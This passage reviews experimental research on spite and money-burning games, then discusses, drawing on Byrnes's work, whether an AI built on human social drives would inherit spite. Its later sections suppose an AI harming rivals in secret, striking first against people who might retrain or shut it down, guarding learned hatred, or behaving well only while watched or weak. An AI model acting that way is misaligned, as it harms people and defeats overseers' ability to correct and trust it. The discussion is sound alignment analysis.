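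The evidence from children fits the second source better. Their hostility appears most reliably when they are behind, and they still direct it at outsiders long after most of them have stopped directing it at classmates. The five- and six-year-olds who paid to be ahead are the hardest to explain this way. They may have enjoyed the other child's loss, but they may also have enjoyed being ahead, which depends on comparison too.

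The age at which spite appears is weak evidence about whether it is innate or learned. Innate tendencies can appear late, as sexual desire does, and a five-year-old has already had years to learn from siblings and playmates. The later decline in spite need not come from learning, because self-control matures over the same years and children might keep the impulse but get better at suppressing it. The large differences between cities in adults' antisocial punishment are harder to explain without learning, but everyone could have the same impulse and learn to handle it differently.

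An experiment could separate dislike of being behind from enjoyment of causing losses by having a young child decide whether to remove another child's reward without ever learning which of them had more. A child who only minds being behind would then have much less reason to remove it, while a child who enjoys causing losses would have as much reason as before.

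## How common destruction is in pooled studies and field experiments

The share of people who destroy other people's money varies widely between experiments. In first-strike games alone, it ranged from zero when the opponent was defenceless to almost 78% when both players could attack. The average over many experiments is about 30%, but fear, retaliation and the way experimenters set up the choice account for much of that. Far fewer people, perhaps one in twenty, will pay to hurt a stranger who is no richer than they are and cannot harm them. That share seems to be higher in some poor or divided places.

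### Ninety-five studies

Karakostas, Tran and Zizzo (2025), in *Experimental insights on antisocial behavior*, pooled 95 studies from 38 countries, with 24,086 participants. They looked for experiments since 2000 in which people could reduce someone else's income with no prospect of making money from it. They left out hypothetical choices and ultimatum games, as well as public goods games with a single stage of punishment, in which they could not tell hostile punishment from punishment meant to encourage cooperation.

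On average, participants destroyed money in 29% of the decisions where they could (95% confidence interval 27% to 32%). They destroyed 20% of the maximum amount (18% to 22%). The unweighted averages for each kind of game were:

| Game | Decisions to destroy | Share of maximum destroyed |
|---|---|---|
| Vendetta games | 60% | 51% |
| Contests with sabotage | 48% | 15% |
| First-strike and mobbing games | 39% | 39% |
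| Joy-of-destruction games | 34% | 29% |
| Allocation games | 25% | 21% |
| Money-burning games | 23% | 16% |
| Social dilemmas with counter-punishment | 14% | 6% |

In a vendetta game, two players take turns and can steal from each other at a cost, so a feud leaves less money for both. In a mobbing game, a player loses everything if all the others in the group nominate them. In an allocation game, such as the ones Fehr and colleagues gave to pupils in Tyrol, a player chooses between ways of dividing money.

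The narrow interval around 29% can mislead because it describes only uncertainty about the average. Rates in individual treatments varied widely, from 0% to 88%, with a standard deviation of 22 percentage points. The average also depends on which games researchers choose to run. More vendetta games and fewer money-burning games would have raised it without people being any more spiteful.

Some of the destruction in the table may have been profitable, because in some contests sabotaging a rival improved a player's chance of winning a prize. Karakostas and colleagues subtracted the sabotage expected of a selfish player when they calculated the amount destroyed, but not when they calculated the share of decisions. The 48% for contests is therefore too high as a measure of destruction for its own sake.

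### Price, inequality and repetition

Because the games differ so much, Karakostas and colleagues ran a second analysis of only joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, with 51 studies and about 16,784 participants. Having to pay reduced the share of decisions to destroy by about 6 percentage points in these games, but had no clear effect on the amount destroyed. Carelessness and mild dislike therefore probably explain only a small part of the destruction. The analysis only distinguishes free from paid destruction, so it can't show whether people act differently at a price of 0.02 than at 0.25, which is what Zizzo and Oswald tried to measure.

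The table shows less destruction in money-burning games, where incomes are unequal, than in joy-of-destruction games. If envy is an important motive, we would expect the opposite. Across all the games, players who were behind by chance also destroyed somewhat less often than players with equal incomes, after controls for other features of the experiments.

This is weaker evidence against envy than it looks, because the experiments compared differ in many other ways. For example, the study's online appendix, *Experimental Insights on Anti-Social Behavior*, reports that participants destroyed money in 38% of decisions when the experimenter had given players their money, and in 19% when players had earned it. Any such difference between the two kinds of game could hide the effect of inequality. With the full set of controls, destruction was slightly less frequent in joy-of-destruction games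 than in money-burning games, though the amounts destroyed were still larger.

A better test of envy compares players who are behind with players who are ahead. In the analysis of joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, the estimated destruction rate was about 8 points higher for players who were behind by chance than for those who were ahead by chance. Envy would produce a difference in this direction, but the estimates are imprecise, and Karakostas and colleagues see little or no evidence of a real asymmetry. Experiments that vary only the gap between players remain better evidence about envy.

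Fair procedures had a clearer effect. In both analyses, people chose to destroy others' payoffs about 9 percentage points less often when players had equal endowments or earned money at equal rates. This fits the money-burning experiments in which players targeted unearned gifts.

Destruction was about 13 percentage points more common in games played once than in repeated ones, as we would expect if fear of retaliation restrains people. If so, destruction should also jump in the last round of repeated games, as it did in Abbink and Sadrieh's experiment. Karakostas and colleagues found no such jump in the 16 papers with data for each round, but none of those papers used the joy-of-destruction game.

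They also found no effect of letting victims see who had destroyed their money. However, they seem to have swapped Abbink and Herrmann's two treatments. They recorded the 26% destruction rate under the treatment where victims could see the destruction and the 10% rate under the one where it was hidden, but the reverse is correct. One swapped pair among more than 200 observations can't have changed the average much, but it turns the best-known evidence for the effect into evidence against it. Destruction seemed less common when people other than the victim were watching, though only four observations support this.

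### Publication bias and an earlier review

Published studies report less destruction than unpublished ones, the opposite of what we would expect if journals preferred surprising results about human nastiness. In joy-of-destruction games, the average rate was 30% in published studies and 42% in unpublished ones. With controls, published studies of joy-of-destruction and money-burning games had rates about 6 percentage points lower than unpublished ones. This gap shrinks, and could be due to chance, if papers that came out after the original search in 2020 are counted as unpublished.

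Karakostas and colleagues could compare published papers only with the unpublished papers they found. An economist who ran a joy-of-destruction game and saw almost no destruction may never have written a paper. The comparison is therefore reassuring about bias among journal editors, but it provides little evidence about experiments that researchers abandoned.

Sanjaya (2023), in *Antisocial behavior in experiments*, reviewed 46 studies and concluded that the main motives for destruction were pure spite and a wish to reduce inequality. Sanjaya also found that experience of conflict helps explain destruction. Karakostas and colleagues, who had more data and gave more weight to precise results, agreed with Sanjaya that destruction is more common in the field than in the laboratory, but they did not find the expected effect of inequality.

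Neither review can show how common each motive is. If 30% of the people in a treatment destroy others' payoffs, all of them could be spiteful, or a few could be spiteful while the rest destroy because they expect an attack. Researchers need to observe several choices by the same person to distinguish these cases.

### Why few people are consistently spiteful

Experimenters who sort people into types by their choices classify very few as spiteful, from 1.7% of Staněk and colleagues' students to just under 7% of Kerschbamer's subjects. These figures don't contradict the pooled rate of 29%, because they measure something different.

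The Slovak students in Bauer and colleagues' experiment show how both can be true, because they look fairly destructive or almost harmless depending on which decisions we count. They said what they would do if the other person had destroyed money and if he had not, and they made a third decision without knowing what he had done. Among students deciding for themselves, the rate of destruction averaged 20% over all three decisions, but it was 4% when the other person had left their money alone. The rate in the other two decisions must therefore have averaged about 28%, almost the same as the pooled rate.

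Occasional impulses can widen the gap further. Suppose nobody has lasting ill will, but everybody destroys on a whim one time in ten. An experiment with one decision would find a rate of 10%. Over ten rounds, 65% of people would destroy something at least once. But if a researcher called people spiteful only when they made three hostile choices out of three, one person in 1,000 would qualify.

The studies that Jeon and Mago review give mixed evidence on whether personality predicts destruction. Kessler and colleagues (2012) found less destruction among neurotic and extraverted people and more among people open to new experiences. Raihani and Deutchman (2017) linked destruction to the "Dark Triad" of narcissism, Machiavellianism and psychopathy. Personality tests should predict destruction reasonably well if it comes mainly from a stable trait. A small group of people may have a lasting taste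 for harm, but their personalities do not explain most of the destruction in these games.

The methods for sorting people into types have their own biases, which may partly cancel out. In the second analysis by Karakostas and colleagues, destruction was about 12 points less common when the same people took part in several treatments. They suggest that people who see several versions of a choice may notice that the researcher is studying hostility, and behave better. But asking people in advance what they would do in each possible case seems to increase destruction. Bauer and colleagues and Staněk and colleagues both used this method and still found little spite.

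### Scarcity in Namibia

Most of these types come from experiments in rich countries, often with students. Prediger, Vollan and Herrmann (2014) ran a joy-of-destruction game with livestock herders in southern Namibia. Some came from areas with poor grazing and others from areas with better grazing, but the areas were similar in politics, culture and social background. According to Jeon and Mago, 32% of the herders paid to reduce the other player's income. Destruction was more common in the poorer areas:

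| | Poor grazing | Better grazing |
|---|---|---|
| All herders | 40% | 23.3% |
| Those who expected to lose money | 93% | 69% |
| Those who did not | 22% | 7% |

These figures suggest that herders in the poor areas expected attacks about as often as herders in the better areas, but were more likely to destroy money whatever they expected. Scarcity therefore does not seem to have made them more suspicious of each other. If p is the share of herders in the poor areas who expected to lose money, then 0.93p + 0.22(1 − p) should equal 0.40, which makes p about 25%. The same calculation gives about 26% for the better areas.

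Even so, pre-emptive retaliation accounts for more than half of the destruction in both areas. About 16% of herders in the poor areas and 5% in the better ones destroyed money without expecting to lose any. The 5% is close to the rate found among Slovak adults. The 16% is much higher, though it may include some herders who thought an attack unlikely but still worried about it.

Prediger and colleagues conclude that long exposure to scarcity and competition makes people more hostile. The herders were not randomly assigned to good or bad land, so other differences between the areas could have contributed. But Saleh (2020) found a similar pattern among Syrian refugees. Those whose part of a camp had fewer facilities were more likely to destroy other people's money, especially money belonging to refugees from other districts.

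The Namibian herders who destroyed money seem to have been much less cooperative than their neighbours. Jeon and Mago also point out that 16% of these herders had contributed more than the median in a public goods game. About half of all players should do so, or somewhat fewer if many contribute the same amount. Jeon and Mago take the 16% as a sign that some people like to influence others' results, for good or ill, but such a low share fits hostility better.

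### Richer farmers as targets

Kebede and Zizzo (2015) ran a money-burning game with farmers in Ethiopia and found that inequality affected destruction. According to Jeon and Mago's summary, the absolute difference between incomes mattered more than the relative difference. This fits the Fehr–Schmidt model, in which having 10 less than a neighbour bothers someone equally whether they have 10 or 100.

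Farmers also burned more money where fewer people had adopted agricultural innovations. Farmers there may avoid trying better crops because they fear their neighbours' envy. If so, envy could cost them far more than the small sums that people burn in experiments. But the correlation could also arise because people in villages that are poor for other reasons are both more hostile and slower to innovate.

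Zeballos (2018) found an even higher rate in Bolivia, where 55% of farmers burned money and more productive farmers were more likely to be victims. Jeon and Mago link this to concern about whether the procedure was fair. Envy explains it equally well, since more productive people usually have more.

### Conflict and group identity

People may be hostile to some strangers and not others, which an average over anonymous strangers would hide. In 2018, Bauer and different colleagues published an experiment with adolescents in eastern Slovakia, where prejudice against Roma people is common. After learning what their peers had done, the adolescents could destroy the money of a Roma person or of someone from their own ethnic group. They were more than twice as likely to follow destructive peers if the victim was Roma, but treated the two groups almost alike when their peers had been peaceful.

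One fixed σ for Roma people and another for everyone else would not predict this, because an adolescent with a fixed dislike of Roma people should discriminate whatever her peers do. Perhaps the adolescents were already hostile, and their peers' example made it acceptable to act on that hostility. Jeon and Mago report that the adolescents' views of what was appropriate also depended more on context when the victim was Roma.

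Bauer, Cahlíková and colleagues found a similar result in *Shifting Punishment on Minorities*, which used a game about scapegoats. People from the Slovak majority could punish an innocent bystander. They treated Roma and majority bystanders alike when nobody had been harmed, but after someone harmed a member of their own group, they directed more of the punishment at Roma bystanders.

American voters also discriminate by politics, according to the studies in Jeon and Mago's review. Mill and Morgan (2022) found more spite towards political opponents, particularly from Clinton voters towards Trump supporters. Trump voters were more spiteful overall but did not treat the two sides differently. In Chowdhury and colleagues' online game, Democrats and Republicans both destroyed more when they learned the other person's politics, though Republicans did so only if they did not know that person's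 income. Only Republicans destroyed more in response to inequality.

Experience of war may have lasting effects on hostility to other groups. Chuah and colleagues (2019) ran one-round games with Acehnese and Javanese people in Indonesia, more than a decade after a long civil conflict. Those who had lived through the conflict destroyed more, especially when the other player belonged to the other ethnic group. They may also have differed from the other participants in other ways, and they may have been more afraid of the other group as well as more hostile to it.

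Dividing people into groups is not enough to produce this hostility. Simunovic and colleagues assigned players to arbitrary groups in their first-strike game and found no significant difference between attacks on insiders and outsiders. This may explain why group identity has a modest effect in the pooled data. In joy-of-destruction and money-burning games, people destroyed about 5 percentage points more of the maximum possible amount when the victim was an outsider, a difference that could be due to chance. An average that combines ethnic groups with a history of conflict and groups invented by an experimenter will understate the hostility between the ethnic groups.

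### Whether the experiment invites destruction

All these rates might be too high if experiments encourage people to destroy. A participant who is told she can reduce a stranger's income may do it because she thinks the researcher wants her to, or because she has nothing else to do.

Pressure from an authority made people destroy considerably more in a 2016 experiment by Karakostas and Zizzo, which supplies most of the evidence on such pressure in the pooled data. But explicitly pushing people to destroy is different from telling them in ordinary instructions that they can. If people destroyed to please the researcher, they should do it most when the researcher will know about it. In Vorlaufer's experiment, they did it least when they had to tell the experimenter in person.

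Participants destroyed money in 40% of decisions in field experiments and 27% in the laboratory, which Karakostas and colleagues take as support for the laboratory results. However, the field experiments in Namibia, Ethiopia and Bolivia used much the same artificial games with different people. They show that students are not unusually nasty, but they don't show whether farmers would destroy anything if no researcher had offered them the chance.

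Boredom is a more serious problem. When Müller and colleagues (2022) gave players another activity alongside the game, destruction fell significantly. Sadrieh and Schröder (2016) also tried to control for the wish to do something and still found some destruction. Karakostas and colleagues add that boredom cannot explain why rates differ between treatments that are equally dull. That is a good reason to trust the comparisons between treatments, but boredom could still inflate the rates themselves.

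The framing of the choice seems to matter even more. Most experimenters describe destruction as something a player can buy. Müller and colleagues instead described it as paying to reduce money that belonged to the whole group, and almost nobody did it. Their game also gave envious players no reason to destroy, because everyone, including the destroyer, lost the same amount and the gaps between them stayed the same. Similarly, when Bauer and colleagues let students destroy a donation to their own university, between 0.4% and 2% did so, even when they could act under the cover of a group.

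These results may mean that the usual description makes destruction seem like a normal purchase, and so produces hostility that people would not otherwise show. Or they may mean that people are hostile to strangers but still care about their own group and university, since the new descriptions changed the victim as well as the wording. The second explanation probably accounts for some of the difference, because a student who dislikes strangers' gains has no particular reason to dislike her university's. An experiment that changed only the wording and kept the same anonymous victim would be a better test.

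A little friendliness can greatly reduce destruction. Blackwell and Diamond (2017) found that 22% of participants destroyed money in an ordinary game, but none did if they had hugged beforehand. Hugging after the first round cut the rate from 23% to 11%. A hug might reduce ill will or just reassure people that their partner will not attack, so we cannot tell from these results which motive it removed.

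Masclet and Rebière (2023) found only slightly less destruction with real money than with hypothetical money, so the use of real money is less of a worry. Their comparison does not show what people would do with large sums.

### The rate that remains

To estimate how many people will pay to hurt a stranger for no other obvious reason, we need experiments in which the stranger is no richer than they are and either cannot attack or has already chosen not to. In most such experiments that charge for destruction, between 0% and about 4% of people deciding alone destroy the stranger's money. In some other unilateral games, including at least two where destruction was free, the rate was between 5% and 15.5%.

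A reasonable estimate is therefore that 3% to 5% of people in ordinary samples will destroy a stranger's money when the price is low, about a seventh of the pooled rate. Some of them may have made a mistake, wanted something to do or enjoyed being ahead, so the share who want a stranger to lose money for its own sake could be lower. The estimate leaves out people who would like to harm a stranger but hold back. Bauer and colleagues' students destroyed about three times as often when an anonymous group gave them cover, so people who hold back may outnumber those who act alone.

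The estimate may also not apply everywhere. In the poor grazing areas of Namibia, 22% of the herders who expected no attack still paid to destroy a neighbour's money.

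## Whether an AI built on human social drives would inherit spite

Most people leave a harmless stranger's money alone, but a few destroy it, and many more do so if they feel wronged or afraid. An AI that faithfully copied human social drives would probably turn hostile in some situations too. Nobody has built such an AI, so this prediction is an inference from experiments on people and a few other primates. Designers might be able to leave out spite without losing much, but an AI that still cared about rank could have reasons to harm its rivals.

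### Brain-like AGI and its reward function

*Brain-like AGI* is a hypothetical general AI that would learn and acquire motives by the same principles as the human brain. In *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives*, Steven Byrnes, a safety researcher at the Astera Institute, treats it as a form of reinforcement learning, in which a system becomes more likely to repeat whatever earns it reward. The *reward function* is the code that determines what earns reward, and programmers can write it however they like. The human counterpart is our *innate drives*, which make pain feel bad and eating when hungry feel good without our having to learn either.

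In *Social drives 1* (2025), Byrnes distinguishes innate drives from desires, which a person learns when the thought of something comes just before a reward. Someone can want world peace, for example, although no innate drive refers to it. Programmers who write an AI's reward function therefore control its desires only indirectly. The AI could develop hostile desires that nobody intended, or lack some that people with the same drives would have.

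Byrnes has worked on this approach for years, and in *Symbol grounding & human social instincts* he proposed reverse-engineering human social instincts as one path to safe AI. He argues that if people can bring about a good future, a sufficiently human-like AI should be able to as well, and that if people can't, we are in trouble whatever we build. He also thinks that without something like these instincts, a brain-like AGI would pursue its reward with no concern for anyone's welfare.

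He does not want an exact copy of human social drives. An AI would not grow up in a human body, in a human culture or at human speed, so the same drives might lead to different behaviour. Some drives are also bad in themselves, and he names bloodlust and status-seeking among the traits designers should probably leave out.

### Four rewards from one circuit

In *Neuroscience of human social instincts* (2024), Byrnes proposes that compassion and spite come from the same circuit. Suppose a woman notices a man she knows. Crude innate detectors in her brain respond to his face or voice. For a fraction of a second, her brain stops attending to her own bodily feelings, and any feeling it represents at that moment is a guess about what he feels. The circuit then produces a reward or a punishment in response to that guess. If she sees him as a friend, his pleasure feels good to her and his distress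 feels bad, and if she sees him as an enemy, the reverse is true.

The reaction is stronger when the encounter excites her more, which generally happens when more seems to be at stake. A boss's mood therefore affects her more than a neighbour's, even if she likes them equally.

The same circuit can also make her want to be admired. Eye contact sets off the detectors strongly, and a man who makes eye contact with her is usually thinking about her. His good feelings reward her most at moments when they are about her, so she learns to want him to think well of her. Byrnes therefore divides the circuit's output into four rewards:

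| | He is not thinking about her | He is thinking about her |
|---|---|---|
| **Friend** | Sympathy reward: she wants him to be happy | Approval reward: she wants him to like and admire her |
| **Enemy** | Schadenfreude reward: she wants him to suffer | Provocation reward: she wants to pick a fight |

Schadenfreude reward leads to spite if she will pay to make him suffer. A simple utility function shows the connection, although Byrnes does not use one and his account is about feelings rather than money:

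U = x + f·a·y

Here x is her money and y is his, f is positive for a friend and negative for an enemy, and a is how much the encounter excites her. When f is negative, −f·a has the same effect as σ in the spite function. She will pay 1 to reduce an enemy's money by 4 if −f·a is above 1/4. She could give money to a friend, ignore a stranger and burn an enemy's money without any change in her character.

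### Why status would not be an innate goal

Byrnes thinks the desire for status can't be a basic drive, even though people compete for status so widely, because status is too abstract for genes to specify. Genes can build a rough detector for a spider or a face, but not for a rise in someone's reputation. In his view, the cortex starts without concepts and builds them from experience as many unlabelled patterns. One pattern might come to represent that a particular person finds you attractive, but it has no label that would let an innate drive respond to that meaning. This is the *symbol grounding problem*.

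On this account, genes might be able to build approval reward. People who have it learn to seek status, claim credit, avoid blame and follow norms. Byrnes sees these as separate results of one drive, and denies that the last three are just ways of getting status. He points out that people sometimes stand up for a principle when they expect everyone to scorn them for it, and that some care how a cartoon character would judge them.

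Byrnes also suggests a separate circuit for a "drive to feel feared", which would make other people's submission rewarding. Some researchers divide status into prestige and dominance. Approval reward would lead people to seek prestige, and the drive to feel feared would lead them to seek dominance.

If Byrnes is right, much of the desire for status comes from the same reward that makes people proud to be honest and helpful, so designers could not remove that desire from an AI without also losing the pride. If status were instead a single innate goal, they could leave it out of the AI's reward function. One critic has argued that status-seeking may not need a social drive, because any agent that likes having power over its surroundings will discover that high status provides it. An AI could then learn to seek status without being given a drive to be admired or feared.

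Byrnes used to think envy was a social instinct, but he now sees it as a kind of frustrated craving. Watching Sally drink juice reminds a child of juice she can't have, which upsets her just as finding no juice in her own lunch bag would. She becomes hostile only when she starts to see Sally as the cause of the bad feeling, and so as an enemy. This fits the Inequity Game, in which children sometimes rejected the smaller share even without a partner. Hostility could explain why they rejected it more often when they had a partner.

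### A hypothesis with little direct evidence

Byrnes presents his account as a hypothesis. In *Neuroscience of human social instincts*, he writes that he is confident about the basic ingredients but calls the specific circuits speculative and "oversimplified at best". He does not know which neurons hold the friend-or-enemy setting. In *Social drives 1*, he writes that it would be elegant if one circuit explained many kinds of behaviour, but there could equally well be two, three or seven. The abstract of a 2026 preprint version still lists spite, alongside compassion and friendship, among the results of innate drives.

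Evidence from other animals supports the friendly half of the circuit more clearly than the hostile half. Rats release trapped companions, but only those they feel friendly towards, which is what the friendly half would produce. Byrnes could not readily find evidence for or against rats going out of their way to hurt rats they hate. Chimpanzees take revenge on thieves, which fits the idea that harm turns someone into an enemy.

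The account also fits the experiments on people fairly well. An anonymous stranger is neither a friend nor an enemy and has no visible face, so most people should care little about his payoff, and in fact few pay to reduce it. People become more hostile when he has destroyed their money or they see him as a rival. But in Levine's much simpler model, ill will also depends on how the other person behaves, so these findings do little to support Byrnes's circuit in particular.

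Byrnes doubts that psychological experiments could settle the question, because he thinks he could easily explain most results whichever way they came out. That flexibility makes his theory a weak basis for predicting what an AI would do.

### Keeping the setting positive

Byrnes thinks designers can and should leave out the schadenfreude and provocation rewards. The easiest way would be to keep the friend-or-enemy setting always positive, so the signs would never reverse and nobody's suffering could be rewarding in itself. In the utility function above, f would always be above zero, so the AI would never reduce someone's payoff as an end in itself, even if doing so were free.

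A permanently positive setting would not guarantee that the AI cared about everyone. In *Social drives 1*, Byrnes lists five reasons why people may feel too little sympathy for someone who is suffering: they may see him as an enemy, not pay attention to him, not see him as a person, think he doesn't matter, or wrongly believe he is fine. Because a friend's distress is unpleasant, people also have a motive to slip into one of these states. The AI could still slip into any of them except seeing someone as an enemy. It would not go out of its way to hurt the people it overlooked, but it might not avoid hurting them.

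### Fighting bullies without spite

Byrnes argues that an AI would not need spite to stand up to people who harm others, because sympathy for the victims, together with ordinary planning, would give it enough reason to do so.

For example, suppose a bully is about to cost his victim 6, and an AI can prevent this by paying 1 to take 4 from the bully. If the AI puts a weight of s on each of their payoffs, it will intervene when 6s > 1 + 4s, or s > 1/2. If it felt spite towards the bully instead of sympathy, with σ = 1/4, any sympathy for the victim would be enough. So removing spite makes the AI less willing to intervene, but designers could make up for this by giving it more sympathy.

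Byrnes's reply works less well when the AI itself is the victim. In a single anonymous ultimatum game, an AI that wished the proposer well would accept any offer above zero, and a proposer who knew this would offer almost nothing. An AI without spite could still refuse low offers when this would get it better ones later. But many people refuse low offers even when they can gain nothing by it, and they may be exploited less because others know this. An AI dealing with equals might need the same protection, though a very powerful one would hardly need it.

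### What the AI might fail to understand

Byrnes is less sure whether leaving an emotion out would damage the AI's ability to understand people. In his account, the brain learns to recognise feelings from its own experience and then applies this to others. An AI that had never felt spite might therefore have trouble recognising it in someone else. Byrnes suggests that designers might need to include spite at a very low level, or only during training.

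Designers might also be able to avoid the human method by letting the AI watch people until it forms its own concepts of their emotions, then finding those concepts inside the system and labelling them. Byrnes leans towards this option, but if designers stop updating the labels, they may lose their original meaning as the AI learns more about the world. If designers keep updating them, new technology may eventually produce situations in which the labels no longer match what the designers intended.

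Leaving spite out may do less damage than Byrnes fears. The circuit he describes needs to recognise only pleasure and displeasure, and an AI without spite would feel both. It could still tell that a humiliated man was suffering. It might not realise that his rival was enjoying the humiliation, and so might fail to predict what the rival would do next. But people can often work out motives they don't share, and an AI that had read a lot about human spite could probably do the same.

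Including spite only during training seems riskier. Byrnes thinks desires fade once they stop leading to reward, so an AI's wish to see its enemies suffer should fade after designers fix the setting. But he expects an advanced AI to look ahead and protect the values that matter to it, so if it had already learned to hate someone, it might try to keep the hatred.

### Whether friendliness and hostility can be separated

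A commenter on *Notes on technical alignment via human-like social drives* suspects that the friendly and hostile halves of these drives are "structurally unified", so whatever leads an AI to have friends is likely to lead it to have enemies too. The commenter also expects that the more capable a system becomes, the more strongly it will resist attempts to separate the two halves.

Byrnes's account partly answers the objection if it is about innate circuits. He suspects that different groups of cells control the friendly and hostile halves, even if both work in similar ways. Within the friendly half, he thinks sympathy and approval come from the same circuit in different situations, and he thinks the same of schadenfreude and provocation within the hostile half. Even if a single setting controlled both halves, programmers could still prevent it from becoming negative.

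The objection is stronger if it is about what the AI would learn. An AI that cares about its friends has a reason to act against anyone who threatens them, and it could learn to treat such people as opponents whatever its reward function specified about enemies. This would not be spite, because harming them would be a means of protecting someone else, though the people harmed might not care about the distinction. The harm should also stop once the threat was over.

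Evidence from people suggests that kindness does not require spite towards strangers. The older pupils in Tyrol were more altruistic and less spiteful than the younger ones. Kindness and punishment are harder to separate, since most of the people who rejected every unequal ultimatum offer in Brañas-Garza and colleagues' study shared their own money equally. Still, about 45% of Staněk and colleagues' students would not destroy a partner's money even if the partner had destroyed theirs. These students may have had hostile drives that a small loss didn't trigger, so their choices don't show how someone without such drives would behave.

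### Concern for rank without spite

Keeping the friend-or-enemy setting positive would not remove a wish to beat other people. Suppose an AI puts a weight of s on another agent's payoff out of sympathy, and also gets satisfaction λ from each unit of its own lead:

U = x + s·y + λ(x − y)

If the AI pays 1 to remove 4 from the other agent, its lead grows by 3. It will do this if 3λ > 1 + 4s, that is, if

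λ > (1 + 4s)/3

Without sympathy, the AI destroys others' payoffs only if λ, the strength of its wish for a lead, is above 1/3. If its sympathy, s, is 1/4, λ has to be above 2/3. Sympathy raises the threshold, but a strong enough wish for a lead still outweighs it. The AI then destroys just as a spiteful one would, although it never sees anyone as an enemy.

An AI that only wanted to come first would be less dangerous to people it had already overtaken than one that wanted the largest possible lead. If the first AI were far more capable than any human, it would gain no rank by holding people back, and its rivals would probably be other AIs. The second would always have something to gain from making others worse off. Designers who kept some concern for rank would therefore need to know which of these motives they were keeping.

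Spite and concern for rank seem at least partly separate. The students in France sabotaged others mainly to move up in rank, while players in other experiments destroyed money after a contest was over. But a wish for a larger lead could explain both findings, and no experiment has removed one motive and checked whether the other remained.

An AI with a drive to feel feared would have another reason to cause harm. It would want others to submit, and its threats would be more convincing if it sometimes carried them out.

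### A comparison motive without hostility

People who feel benign envy mind being behind, but they want to improve their own position rather than harm anyone. An AI with a permanently positive setting might react similarly to a rival's success. If Byrnes is right that envy begins as frustrated craving, the AI could still feel the craving but could not then see the rival as an enemy.

An AI might still decide that sabotage was the easiest way to catch up. Low earners in Gangadharan and colleagues' experiment destroyed less when they had a chance to move up. Designers could therefore try to give an AI honest ways to improve its position and make sabotage difficult. That should work better with a weak AI than with one that can find its own opportunities for sabotage.

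### What power would change

Much of the destruction in games comes from fear, as in Abbink and de Haan's first-strike game. We would therefore expect an AI with nothing to fear to be less destructive than a person with the same drives.

An AI would not necessarily start out in that position, since people might be able to switch it off or retrain it, and other AIs might be able to attack it. Keeping its friend-or-enemy setting positive would not remove the danger that it strikes first, because someone can do that to protect herself without feeling any ill will. Keeping the setting positive might do more to prevent pre-emptive retaliation in joy-of-destruction games, where destroying the other player's money protects nobody. In Byrnes's terms, a player who expects an attack may start to see the other as an enemy, which an AI could not do if its setting stayed positive.

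Power could also remove restraints on spite. In some experiments, though not all, people destroyed more of others' earnings when they could hide their role. An AI powerful enough to avoid exposure and retaliation would lose two reasons for restraint that seem to matter to some people.

Byrnes says he went back and forth for a long time on a similar problem, which he presents as a debate between a pessimist and an optimist. The pessimist says that when he is tempted to lie, he often imagines getting caught and feeling ashamed. An AI intelligent enough to be certain that nobody could catch it might not imagine this. The optimist replies that he hardly minds annoying people by disagreeing with them in public, as long as he is confident that he is right. He mainly wants to avoid failing to be the honest person he takes pride in being.

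Byrnes concludes that some good motives could survive an extreme imbalance of power, but only if designers set the AI up correctly. An AI that behaved well only because it feared getting caught might wait until it had a safe plan for misbehaving.

The experiments offer modest support for optimism. Most people do not destroy a stranger's money, even when he can't retaliate and will never learn who they are. But the sums are small, and people bring to the laboratory habits they formed in a world where others can punish them, so the experiments can't show how people would behave if they had never had to answer to anyone.

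The loss of fear and the loss of restraint would have opposite effects, and which matters more depends on the AI's other motives. An AI with no ill will and no wish to beat anyone would have few hostile impulses to restrain, but one with hidden ill will might behave well only while it was weak.

### Three possible designs

The evidence suggests different risks for an AI with all the human drives, one that keeps concern for status but not spite, and one with only sympathy and approval rewards. In Byrnes's terms, the three designs would include:

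| | Sympathy and approval | Schadenfreude and provocation | Drive to feel feared and other competitive drives |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Full copy** | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| **Status without spite** | Yes | No | Yes |
| **Sympathy and approval only** | Yes | No | No |

An AI with a full copy of human social drives would probably ignore most strangers' payoffs and become hostile to those who harmed it, threatened it or competed with it. This is a fairly safe prediction if the AI closely resembled a person, because people behave this way in many games. It is much harder to predict how often the AI would be hostile. An estimated 3% to 5% of people will pay to hurt a harmless stranger, but that is not the probability that an AI would be spiteful. Byrnes believes people differ in personality largely because their innate drives differ in strength. If so, how spiteful the AI was would depend on whose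 drives the designers imitated, and every copy of it might start with the same drives.

The AI might also not learn the restraint that children seem to acquire towards their classmates, and it might not see people as members of its own group. Byrnes has said that nobody can know in advance how an AI that grew up among other AIs would classify humans. That classification could matter more than the AI's general level of spite, since the Slovak adolescents followed destructive peers much more readily when the victim was Roma.

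This AI should not pay to hurt someone who was neither a rival nor a threat. That prediction deserves moderate confidence because it follows almost directly from the design, but it could be wrong if Byrnes has misunderstood the circuit or if the AI learned hostility in some other way.

We can be about as confident that such an AI would sometimes have reasons to harm its rivals, because this follows from wanting a higher rank, whatever circuit produces that want. Some of the French students acted on such reasons even when rank earned them nothing. The AI would have most reason to harm rivals in secret, since it would also want approval and people tend to disapprove of open destruction. We can't get a good estimate of how often this would happen from the experiments, because an AI with far greater opportunities might behave very differently from students paying 5 cents a point to lower one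 another's scores.

Giving an AI only sympathy and approval drives is closest to what Byrnes recommends, and it seems the least likely of the three options to lead to deliberate harm out of hostility. But the AI would still care about status, because approval reward makes people want prestige. It might undermine another AI that people admired more, or manipulate people to win their admiration. Byrnes warns that an AI that learned from a particular person's approval could easily become willing to lie and cheat for that approval, because seeming honest is probably easier to learn than being honest.

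He would prefer an AI whose pride in honesty came from already disliking confusion and enjoying understanding things. He thinks some people come to care about telling the truth this way, although he is still unsure how the process works.

Sympathy can also lead to harm. Byrnes expects that an AI with only sympathy reward might keep everyone drugged and happy against their will, and he relies on approval reward to make it respect what people want. Such harm would not be spite, but the AI's designers would still have to prevent it.

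This third design deserves the least confidence, because no experiment has tested people known to lack the hostile half. A unilateral game with equal endowments would be a sensible early test of such an AI. But an AI that wanted approval would have a reason to behave well whenever it suspected its designers were watching, so the test would be informative only if they could convince it that they were not.

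## Spite in AI systems trained by other means

Byrnes hopes to choose an AI's innate drives by writing its reward function. Most developers have less direct control over a system's motives, which result from training on examples, scores or people's opinions of its answers. Such training could produce spite even if nobody tried to copy human instincts. Many language models have readily punished unfairness in tests so far, but the tests provide little evidence that the models have a lasting wish for others to lose.

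### A broader definition of spite

In *Making AIs less likely to be spiteful*, Macé, DiGiovanni and Clifton (2023) explain how training might produce spite. They wrote the report for the Center on Long-Term Risk, which studies conflict between advanced AI systems and other possible causes of large-scale suffering.

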